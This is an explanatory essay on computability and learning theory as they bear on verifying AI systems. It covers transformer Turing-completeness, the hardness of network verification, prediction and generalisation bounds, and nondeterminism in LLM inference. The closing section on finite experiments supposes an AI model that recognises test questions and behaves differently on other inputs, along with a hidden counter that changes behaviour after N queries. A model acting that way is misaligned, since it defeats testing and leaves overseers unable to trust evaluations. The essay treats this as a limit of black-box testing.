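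All of these results rely on hardmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the first proof for softmax attention. Softmax is bad at picking out a single position but good at counting, because equal weights on all positions give the share of tokens of a certain kind. The proof therefore simulates a counter machine, which holds a few whole numbers and can raise them, lower them and compare them with zero. Counter machines can compute everything computable, but may need exponentially more steps than a Turing machine. The proof also multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text length and needs an encoding of the distances between tokens. Without this encoding, the formal language behind the proof cannot even recognise palindromes.

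Brösamle and Eckstein use standard softmax and round the numbers, but let the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the run length. They first construct a hardmax transformer whose internal numbers are nearly all −1, 0 or 1. They then switch to softmax and add small layers that move each value back to the nearest of these three, which works as long as the error is at most 1/4. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for this in contexts of up to around 10^38 tokens.

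The table gives rough orders of growth for simulating a machine that runs for *t* steps on *s* cells.

| Construction | Attention | Precision | Steps needed | Text in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | none (recurrent) | grows as *s* | *t* | current input only |
| Pérez and colleagues | hardmax | log *t* | *t* | all, about *t* |
| Qiu and colleagues | hardmax | log *t* | up to *t* log *t* | all, about *t* log *t* |
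| Li and Wang, one queue | hardmax | fixed | *t* × *s* | *s* |
| Li and Wang, many queues | hardmax | fixed | *t* × *s*^*c*, for any chosen *c* > 0 | *s* |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | grows as *t* | exponential in *t* | all, exponential in *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log *t*, with depth and width log *t* | *t* | *t*, or *s* with summaries |

Every proof in the table relies on something that grows. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a family of transformers, one for each input length, although people read them as statements about a single model. They compare this with logic circuits. Any problem that an algorithm can solve has a circuit for each input length, but nobody concludes that a single circuit is universal. The objection is right about deployed models, which have a fixed window and fixed precision. It has less force against Li and Wang, whose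 transformer keeps the same weights for every input and changes only the window and the encoding of distances within it. A Turing machine similarly has a fixed rule table and a tape that grows as needed.

### What training finds

All these theorems state that suitable weights exist, but they don't establish that training would find them. For example, transformers are known to struggle to learn parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Yet in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer by hand that does this perfectly in one pass.

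*A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every learning algorithm there is a network with real-valued weights that the algorithm cannot recover, whichever samples of the network's behaviour it receives. This obstacle disappears if weights and data have a fixed number of decimal places, but no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values represent the original ones faithfully. The theorem is about copying a function on the real numbers exactly, which training in practice does not require.

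*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) points out that fixed precision leaves a given network structure with only finitely many possible weight settings, so if one of them reproduces a Turing machine, the probability of hitting on it is not zero. That probability may still be far too small to matter.

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised learning procedure that prefers small and simple transformers. The procedure is trained on the correct chains of thought for all inputs up to some length. For every problem their construction covers, if that length is large enough, the procedure finds a transformer that is correct on inputs of all lengths. The theorem does not give the required length, and the procedure is not gradient descent.

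Brösamle and Eckstein tested how well such theory predicts actual training. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm for Sudoku, which tries a digit, continues, and goes back when it hits a contradiction. A six-layer model learned this well if it wrote a summary after every 512 tokens and continued from the summary alone. Without summaries, a model of the same size that had trained on puzzles needing up to 16,384 tokens failed well before that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This fits their own construction, in which the model's size has to grow, better than earlier ones, in which its precision has to grow. They also trained a larger model to use summaries, but only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens without them. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of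 which takes between one and nine million tokens without summaries.

This result covers only one task and one algorithm, and they warn that even their more realistic theorems overestimate what transformers learn. Transformers are hard to train on some tasks that a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states and no tape) can do. So a Turing-complete class may contain many networks that no training run would produce, and the class may be undecidable only because of those networks.

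### The cost of verification as the class widens

The simplest networks are feed-forward ones with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. They always halt and have a fixed number of inputs, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Verifying them means deciding whether some input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, for example above 100. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is nevertheless NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds them in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

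The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A simplified version of the reduction works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input *x* between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*.
2. Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − *S*), where *S* is the sum of its three terms. This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
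3. Each variable also contributes 2·ReLU(*x* − ½) + 2·ReLU(½ − *x*), which is 1 if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, and less than 1 in between.
4. The output is the sum of all these numbers.

With *m* clauses and *n* variables, the output can reach *m* + *n* if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Step 3 prevents inputs of ½ from reaching this value. For the two clauses "*a* or *b* or *c*" and "not *a* or not *b* or *c*", the input (½, ½, 0) gives both clauses the value 1, but the output is only 3. The input (1, 0, 0) gives the full 5. A fast and exact verifier for ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

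Verification is hard because there are so many cases. Once we fix which ReLU units are active and which output zero, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. But 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits. Many of these patterns may be impossible or irrelevant in a trained network, and the theorem is only about the worst case.

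Verification becomes harder when inputs can have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformer encoders that read a whole text and then give one verdict. They asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. An encoder always halts, but this question is undecidable for the idealised encoders used in research on expressivity, because a text can describe an entire computation and the encoder only has to check it, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. With fixed-width arithmetic the question becomes decidable, but in some cases it is hard for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, so those cases provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

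Yining Chen and colleagues proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2018) that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent language models with rational weights and unlimited precision assign the same probability to every text. Such a model can use the digits of its numbers to simulate a Turing machine and change its probabilities only if the machine halts. The proof does not work for models with fixed precision.

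### Deployed models, and models with tools

A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed context window, so by itself it is equivalent to a finite table that maps each possible context to next-token probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, the number of rows in the table has about 470,000 digits. Every behavioural property of the table is decidable, but checking every row is infeasible.

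To handle longer texts, the model needs software that chooses which tokens it sees next. Cui and colleagues prove that the power of the whole system depends heavily on this software. If the software replaces old text with a summary of limited length, as several coding assistants do, the system is no more powerful than a finite automaton, so it cannot recognise palindromes of every length or check every sum of two binary numbers. A counting argument shows that this limit takes effect on texts only slightly longer than the window. There are more such texts than summaries, so two different texts must lead to the same summary, and the system treats them alike from then on. Brösamle and Eckstein reach a different result for summaries only because their window and network grow with the memory the task requires.

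The system can compute more if the software keeps the full text in a queue, shows the model the front, drops one token and appends the model's output at the back. Even with a window of two tokens, it can then compute exactly what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input's length. An algorithm can still decide whether the system halts on any given input. But by a standard theorem about machines of this kind, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it accepts at least one input. Verification can therefore be undecidable even with fixed weights, a fixed window and fixed precision, if the input can be arbitrarily long.

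These results assume that each token is chosen deterministically, for example because the seed for the random draws is fixed. The system with summaries is no more powerful than a finite automaton even if it may choose among several permitted tokens and counts as accepting whenever some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Nobody knows whether the same freedom would make the system with the queue more powerful, because the corresponding question about Turing machines has been open since the 1960s.

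Tools remove the limits on memory. Cui and colleagues note that a system that can run Python programs with unlimited memory is Turing-complete, whatever its transformer computes. A system is also Turing-complete if it can read and write to an unlimited external memory and its model carries out each step correctly. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans reported experiments in which a real language model carried out the steps correctly, but he did not prove how a transformer would do this.

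An agent that works with files therefore keeps part of its state outside the network. A proof about the transformer covers one pass in a loop, but a guarantee about the agent has to cover anything the files might contain, including programs the agent wrote. The software around the model is usually much simpler. If every write passes through a filter that allows changes to only one folder, a proof about the filter holds whichever transformer the agent uses, as with the valve program's last step.

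## Theorems that hold for every computable predictor

The participant in the 2022 discussion thought it was very hard to say anything useful about a model as general as a Turing machine. Prediction is a good test of this claim. Researchers have proved theorems about arbitrary predictors since the 1960s, and a language model is a predictor because it gives probabilities for the next token. Most of these theorems use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are only enough short programs to print a tiny share of the possible sequences.

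### A predictor for every computable source

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence of bits from a computable source. The source may be random, in which case its program computes the probability of each next bit. Solomonoff's predictor takes a weighted average of the predictions of all such programs. A program of *k* bits starts with weight 2^−*k*, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each observed bit, the predictor multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit.

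Fourteen years later, as *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts, Solomonoff published a bound on the predictor's errors. Suppose the true source has a program of *k* bits. At each step, let *p* be the probability that the source gives to a 1, and *q* the probability that the predictor gives to it. Then the expected values of (*p* − *q*)², added up over all steps, come to at most (*k* ln 2)/2, or about 0.35*k*. The proof has three steps:

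1. The source's own program is part of the average, with weight 2^−*k*. The predictor therefore gives every sequence at least 2^−*k* times the probability that the source gives it.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities is then at most *k* ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. This logarithm is also a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term is the divergence between the two predictions, a measure of difference that is never negative. So the expected divergences add up to at most 0.69*k*, however long the sequence is.
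3. By a standard inequality, (*p* − *q*)² is at most half the divergence, which gives 0.35*k*.

For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is about 350 over infinitely many steps. The expected number of steps at which the predictor is off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 35,000, and after that its predictions are practically as good as those of someone who knows the source. If the source is deterministic, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the probabilities the predictor gives to the wrong bit add up to at most 0.69*k*, or 693 for a 1,000-bit source. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound on squared errors, because squaring makes small errors much smaller.

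Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this method solves the problem of formalising inductive reasoning, but its guarantee has several weaknesses when applied to real systems. It limits the number of errors but not when they happen. A short program can print zeros for 2^100 steps and then switch to ones, and at the switch the predictor will give a high probability to another zero. The length *k* also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs (in effect, the programming language). Changing the machine adds at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two, but that constant can be larger than *k*. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, the limit for the 1,000-bit source rises from about 350 to about 2,080. The most serious weakness is that no algorithm can compute the predictor's probabilities. A program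 can approximate the weights from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

Could a computable predictor do nearly as well? Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that it could not. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defined a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs a guess for the next bit. The predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. In the following statements, *c* is a constant that depends only on the universal machine:

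- For every predictor of complexity *k*, there is a computable sequence, of complexity at most *k* + *c*, on which every single guess is wrong.
- A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n* − *c*.
- For every *n* there is a predictor that does this, and its complexity is larger than *n* only by a term of order log *n*.

A program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess proves the first statement. Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 in a tie. It starts with 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, which restores the tie. The sequence simply alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. The second statement follows because a predictor with complexity well below *n* fails on a sequence with complexity below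 *n*. For the third, Legg builds into the predictor the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce endless output. The predictor can then work out how long to wait for those programs and follow one that matches the data.

On its worst sequence, a deterministic predictor is wrong every time, and one that guesses at random is still wrong about half the time. This is because the program that generates the sequence can estimate the random predictor's probabilities and always output the less likely bit.

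Legg also proved a limit on what can be proved about predictors. For any consistent system of axioms that can express such claims, there is a number *m* such that, for every *n* above *m*, the axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. Suppose a program searched through all proofs until it found one for some predictor, then output that predictor. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly log *n* bits to specify *n*, so the predictor would have a complexity of about log *n*. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about *n*. For large *n* this is a contradiction, so the search finds nothing, provided the axioms also prove no false claims of this kind. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg puts *m* at around 1,000 bits.

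Legg concludes that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to be experimental. But the theorem rules out only proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to some complexity. The proof about the capping step, for example, works for a program of any complexity.

### Whether capable systems have to be opaque

Some participants in online discussions about AI safety infer from Legg's theorem that AI systems will inevitably become more complicated, and so harder to interpret, as they improve. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) uses the theorem in a broader argument, which Wyeth labels intuitive speculation, against the hope that somebody could write a short, elegant algorithm for intelligence that would be safe because people understood it. Wyeth thinks such an algorithm may well exist, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks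 like noise. For example, the code for training a transformer is fairly simple, but the resulting language model is not. Wyeth also argues that a perfectly compressed object is indistinguishable from noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression, so a mind full of deep knowledge might look from outside like "executable noise".

No computable predictor is the best, because for each one, another does better on some sequence. Solomonoff's predictor is the best in a wider class, the predictors that a program can approximate from below, but Wyeth considers this class arguably contrived.

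A predictor's high complexity is a weak reason to think it is opaque. Kolmogorov complexity measures how many bits it takes to describe a system, regardless of how those bits are arranged. One participant in these discussions pointed out that Wikipedia has far more complexity than anyone can keep in mind, yet people find what they want in it because it is clearly structured. Legg's theorem would also hold for a predictor with a billion bits of neatly labelled facts.

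Legg's own paper gives a further reason for doubt. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the *n*th bit in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all large *n*. On seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and follows the first one that matches. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take too long for anyone to compute in practice. The short predictor is also useless in practice, because it takes exponential time. Legg notes that his proof that some sequences require a complex predictor works equally well for any measure of complexity, including one that counts running time, as long as flipping one bit adds little complexity. So a predictor that can learn every sequence that a fairly short, fast program can generate must be long or slow. This version supports the claim that a fast and very general predictor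 has to be long, but it still does not follow that the predictor is unreadable.

In a later post, *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth explains that the theorem is easy to misapply because there is no hard division between an algorithm and its input. A short program could read the first part of its input as the description of a learning algorithm, then run that algorithm on the rest. Legg's adversary can defeat this program only if it has access to the first part. Language models are in a similar position, since they are trained on a huge amount of text before they have to learn from a prompt. A comment on Wyeth's earlier post gives a simpler reason why language models are complicated, one that needs no theorem. A system that has learned that tyres are usually black must store this somewhere, and there are a great many such facts.

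### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems are about learners that generalise from labelled examples. Suppose an unknown rule takes two bits and returns one. There are four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner has seen that 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1 and 10 gives 1. The only two rules that fit these examples are "or", which gives 1 for the input 11, and "exclusive or", which gives 0. Whatever the learner predicts for 11, it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same happens with any other three examples, so on average over all 16 rules, every learner gets the unseen input right half the time. This average is the same whether the learner is deterministic or tosses a coin.

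David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Averaged over all ways of labelling the inputs with two labels, every learner is 50 per cent accurate on unseen examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reject the common conclusion that each problem needs its own specially designed method, because the average gives every labelling the same weight and nearly all labellings are patternless. A little structure is enough to change the result. If we know that switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0, then "exclusive or" is impossible, and the learner can be sure that 11 gives 1.

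Goldblum and colleagues prove that if labels are random, then with high probability no classifier with a short description can fit them, however it was found. With a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier of 10,000 bits can reduce its average loss by only about 0.007 from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, leaving aside a small constant. A classifier that does much better can be used to compress the labels. They used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard collections of photographs and of many tables of data, which rules out with very high confidence that these labels are random.

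They also turned tables, including data on airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks provably generalised well even though the tables have no spatial structure. This suggests that quite different datasets share a kind of simplicity that one learner can use. This is an empirical observation, though, and no theorem guarantees that the next dataset will be simple too.

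### A guarantee for any model that compresses

If a short description fits a lot of data, it will probably fit new data from the same source as well. This idea, known as Occam's razor, has an exact form. Suppose a model has a description of *k* bits in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data, and *n* independent training examples come from one source. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most

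√((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

The proof is again short:

1. For one model chosen in advance, the chance that the training examples make its error rate look better than it is by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²).
2. Divide the permitted failure probability δ among all possible models, so that a model with a *k*-bit description gets the share δ·2^−*k*. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ.
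3. Set e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ·2^−*k* and solve for ε.

With a million bits and 100 million examples, the gap is about 0.06. With a million examples, it is 0.59, which is too large to be much use.

This theorem makes no assumptions about architecture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that it holds even if the models to choose from are all possible programs. The condition is also easy to check. Nobody can compute a model's Kolmogorov complexity, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the model can serve as *k*, as long as it includes the decompression program. The conclusion is useful because it limits errors on untried inputs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the error of a network with millions of weights, which holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The participant's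 pessimism in 2022 therefore went too far, since this useful theorem covers all programs, including those of the next paradigm.

However, the guarantee covers only average performance on new inputs from the same source as the training data. A model that does something disastrous on one input in a million can easily satisfy it. If the source changes after training, the theorem no longer applies.

Language models need a modified version, because the tokens of a text are not independent. Treating whole documents as the examples doesn't solve the problem, because the models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, and compressing a model enough to get a meaningful bound makes it predict much worse. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds a narrower quantity: how well the model would predict if the next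 token after each training context were drawn again from the same source.

Their bound depends mainly on the compressed size of the model per training token. In a typical case with about 20 training tokens per weight, three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows a gap of about 1.8 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction loss based on the natural logarithm). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is around 3.8, which is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens. Pure guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so the guarantee is informative but far from tight. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with published training data, and found that it improved with model size. They leave open how well predictions on these contexts carry over to whole new texts, or to the quality of what a model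 writes.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) objects that such bounds cover compressed or rounded copies of language models, not the models people use. The objection is fair, although a developer who wanted the guarantee could deploy the copy.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) obtained much shorter descriptions of a model by recording how it learned instead of its weights. A student model proposes batches of training text from its own distribution. A teacher model, which trains on real data, chooses one of them, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting point, the random seed and the list of choices can repeat the process. A choice takes many bits to record only where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. For models with about 20 training tokens per weight, the list takes roughly one bit per weight,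 which reduces the largest term in the bound to a third of its value at three bits per weight.

They also found that among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions, and that the bits per weight fell steadily with size. If this trend continues beyond the models tested, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero. The description is of the student, not the teacher, and calculating its length requires a special training run. The result counts against a literal reading of Wyeth's image of noise. Developers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so a student that can be described with only one bit per weight is far from incompressible, although the description is a list of choices between batches of text and does not help anyone understand the model.

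### Why networks might prefer simple functions

The Occam bound applies when a model has a short description, but it gives no reason to expect one. A theorem that Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s offers a possible reason. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a universal machine halts with output *x* when its program is chosen by coin flips. Levin's coding theorem states that *P*(*x*) equals 2^−*K*(*x*), up to a constant factor, where *K*(*x*) is the complexity of *x*. The probability is at least 2^−*K*(*x*) because the coin flips produce the shortest program for *x* with exactly that probability. Conversely, if many long programs together make *x* likely, one can list the likely outputs and give them short code words, so *x* must also have a short program.

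Random programs therefore produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones. A similar upper bound on an output's probability holds for any computable map from random settings to outputs, if the map has a short description. One can describe an output of probability *P* by giving the map and then a code word of about log₂(1/*P*) bits, so an output with a high probability cannot be complex. Because the bound only limits probability from above, some simple outputs may still be very rare. For a neural network, the settings are the weights and the output is the function it computes. The argument does not depend on layers or attention, so it would apply to future designs as well.

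To apply the bound, researchers have to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something they can calculate, such as the size of a compressed file, and the result is then no longer a theorem. The bound also contains an unknown constant, which can be too large for the functions being studied. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment with small networks that take seven bits and return one. Such a function is a table of 128 bits, so a constant of a few hundred bits would make the bound vacuous. The evidence that these networks favor simple functions therefore comes from the experiment. The networks had two hidden layers of 40 units, enough to express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions, but with random weights, every function that came up frequently was simple.

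Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and GPT models with random weights also preferred simple sequences. However, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the preference breaks down for some activation functions and settings, though these are uncommon in practice. The preference therefore depends partly on the design, and a future design might lack it.

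The theorem is also about random weights, whereas developers use trained ones. Training could strengthen or weaken the bias, and singular learning theory is an attempt to explain the bias from the geometry of the loss instead. Even a strong bias towards simplicity would not ensure that a network learns what its developers want. For example, the image classifier that recognised dolphins by the colour of the water had probably learned the simpler rule.

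### Sequences that a fast predictor can learn

At the end of the 2006 paper, Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, takes this approach in *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026). Kosoy looks for replacements for Kolmogorov complexity that allow fast prediction with few mistakes. The sequences are deterministic, and the number of mistakes may grow no faster than the complexity of the sequence, apart from logarithmic factors.

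If we ignore computing time, the number of sequences of a given length and complexity determines which measures allow this. If there are *N* such sequences, a predictor can go with the majority of those that still fit the data. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the predictor makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or 10 if there are 1,024 candidates. Kosoy proves that a predictor can keep its mistakes within a given bound if and only if log *N* grows no faster than about that bound. Kolmogorov complexity easily meets this condition, because there are fewer than 2^(*m*+1) programs of up to *m* bits, but no algorithm can compute the majority's prediction.

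One of Kosoy's replacements is the size of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules in which each rule is either a single symbol or joins two earlier results. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with all bits flipped: 01, 0110, 01101001. Each doubling needs two rules, one for the new string and one for its flipped version, so about 40 rules generate the first million bits. For a sequence of length *n* with *m* rules, Kosoy's algorithm makes at most on the order of *m* log *n* mistakes, which here is about 800 times an unknown constant. The algorithm builds on LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s, and runs in little more than linear time if *m* stays small.

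This is a guarantee for a practical algorithm, which neither Solomonoff nor Legg could provide, but it covers only highly repetitive sequences. English text contains too much that is new, and for a random sequence *m* is so large that the bound is useless. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) extends the approach to automata that read the digits of a position from right to left, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) extends it to a richer class of descriptions, with a tradeoff between efficiency and expressivity. Kosoy remarks that deep learning predicts the next token extremely well in practice, but that there are few examples with strong, rigorous bounds on its mistakes.

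## What black-box queries can prove, and where determinism matters

According to the footnote on determinism in the 2022 discussion, Rumbelow's black-box methods already seem to assume it. Whether they do depends on the meaning of the word, because people use "determinism" for at least three different assumptions:

- The same input and history always give the same output.
- No memory carries over, so earlier queries have no effect on the next answer.
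- The tester controls everything the output depends on, including the seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws.

A system can meet some of these conditions but not others. A coffee machine that gives away every tenth cup always does the same thing after the same history, but it has a memory. A language model on a company's server may have no memory between conversations but sample its words using a random seed that users cannot see.

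Computability theory needs only the first assumption, which holds even for a machine that tosses coins, because the tosses can count as part of its input. The theorem about capped outputs therefore covers such a machine too. In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that fair coins do not make any new function computable. If a machine with coins gives the right answer with a probability above one half, a machine without coins can find that answer by trying longer and longer sequences of tosses, until the sequences that lead to one answer have a total probability above one half. This may take 2^100 runs for 100 tosses, but running time does not matter in computability theory.

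The number of queries matters a great deal when a tester cannot set the seed and so cannot control the random outcomes.

### The price of a hidden seed

Suppose a researcher covers one patch of a photograph, and a classifier's chance of saying "dog" falls from 0.62 to 0.58. If the researcher can read off the exact score, one query per image shows the drop. If the classifier only gives a label, drawn at random with that chance, the researcher has to estimate both chances by counting. With *n* queries per image, the standard error of the difference is

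√((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / *n*) = √(0.479 / *n*).

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.04 equal to 2.80 × √(0.479 / *n*) gives *n* ≈ 2,350.

To map a photograph divided into 196 patches, the researcher needs 197 queries in the first case and about 463,000 in the second, or about 2,350 for each of 197 images. Even with that many queries, about ten patches would seem to matter by chance if none had any effect. The standard correction for this raises the number of queries per image to about 6,000.

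A researcher who can control the seed recovers most of the loss. Suppose the classifier draws a number between 0 and 1 and says "dog" if the number is below the image's score. If the researcher can make it use the same number for both images, the labels differ only when that number falls between their scores of 0.58 and 0.62, which happens in 4 per cent of pairs. A single difference proves that the patch matters, and forty pairs give an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one.

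| What the researcher can see or set | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 1 |
| Labels only, same random number for both images | about 40 |
| Labels only, hidden seed | about 2,350 |
| Labels only, most probable label every time | no number is enough |

The last row describes temperature zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and at zero the model always picks its most probable option. Since 0.62 and 0.58 are both above one half, the classifier outputs "dog" for both images and the effect disappears. Removing the randomness can also distort an average. *GYROval* (2026) cites a true/false evaluation in which lowering the temperature from one to zero raised the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance.

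### Language models at temperature zero

In practice, temperature zero does not even make a language model's answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other eight said "New York City".

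The differences start with rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. When a server runs a language model, that order changes with the batch size, the number of requests processed together, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that results vary because the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Running a language model typically involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

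So the server as a whole is deterministic, and the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers. The third assumption fails because other people's requests are an input that a user can't see or control. When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Testers control less of the input on commercial services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that successive requests may go to different chips, and shows that the probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the chips also change the answers. Reasoning models are affected most, since a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of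 thought. Some of these models also don't let the tester choose the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own interface rejects the setting for them, while DeepSeek's documentation states that its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

Reading the score only partly solves the problem, because scores fluctuate too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models on single chips and changed only the other requests in the batch. They compared the token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. The fluctuations were similar for all four models, significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. The scores 0.62 and 0.58 both lie in the noisy range, so a careful researcher would repeat each query a few times to see whether the 0.04 difference is larger than the noise.

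The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has changed quickly. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds instead of 26 for a batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model, a slowdown of about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cut the average slowdown to about 34 per cent in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which gives testers the control that reduced 2,350 queries to 40. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism cut a whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent, and suggests that this is why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) puts the loss at up to 74 per cent.

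More recent deterministic systems are much faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system takes 4 to 17 per cent longer per output token than standard settings, whereas existing deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and leaves the routines unchanged. It also mentions Vosti, a system whose developers formally verified that its inference is deterministic. Repeatability can thus become a theorem about the software, although users of a hosted model would still depend on the provider to run it.

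### Why no finite experiment is enough

Even if the system is deterministic and the tester controls every input, the system's memory can make a test inconclusive. In 1956, Moore studied machines with finitely many states, which an experimenter can operate but not open. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in some longer one.

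Suppose the valve program from the radiator example also had a counter and a rule that opens the valve fully after *N* queries, whatever the temperature. A tester who stops at or before query *N* sees only the original program's behavior. Since *N* can be any number, no fixed number of queries can rule out a change of this kind. The counter also needs little memory, since 40 bits are enough to count past a trillion.

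If the tester can restart the system before every query, the counter resets each time. But restarting does not expose a system that treats test questions differently from other inputs. An AI model that recognises test questions and behaves differently on everything else would pass any test made of such questions. A table containing only the answers to the test questions would also look competent, though it could not answer anything else.

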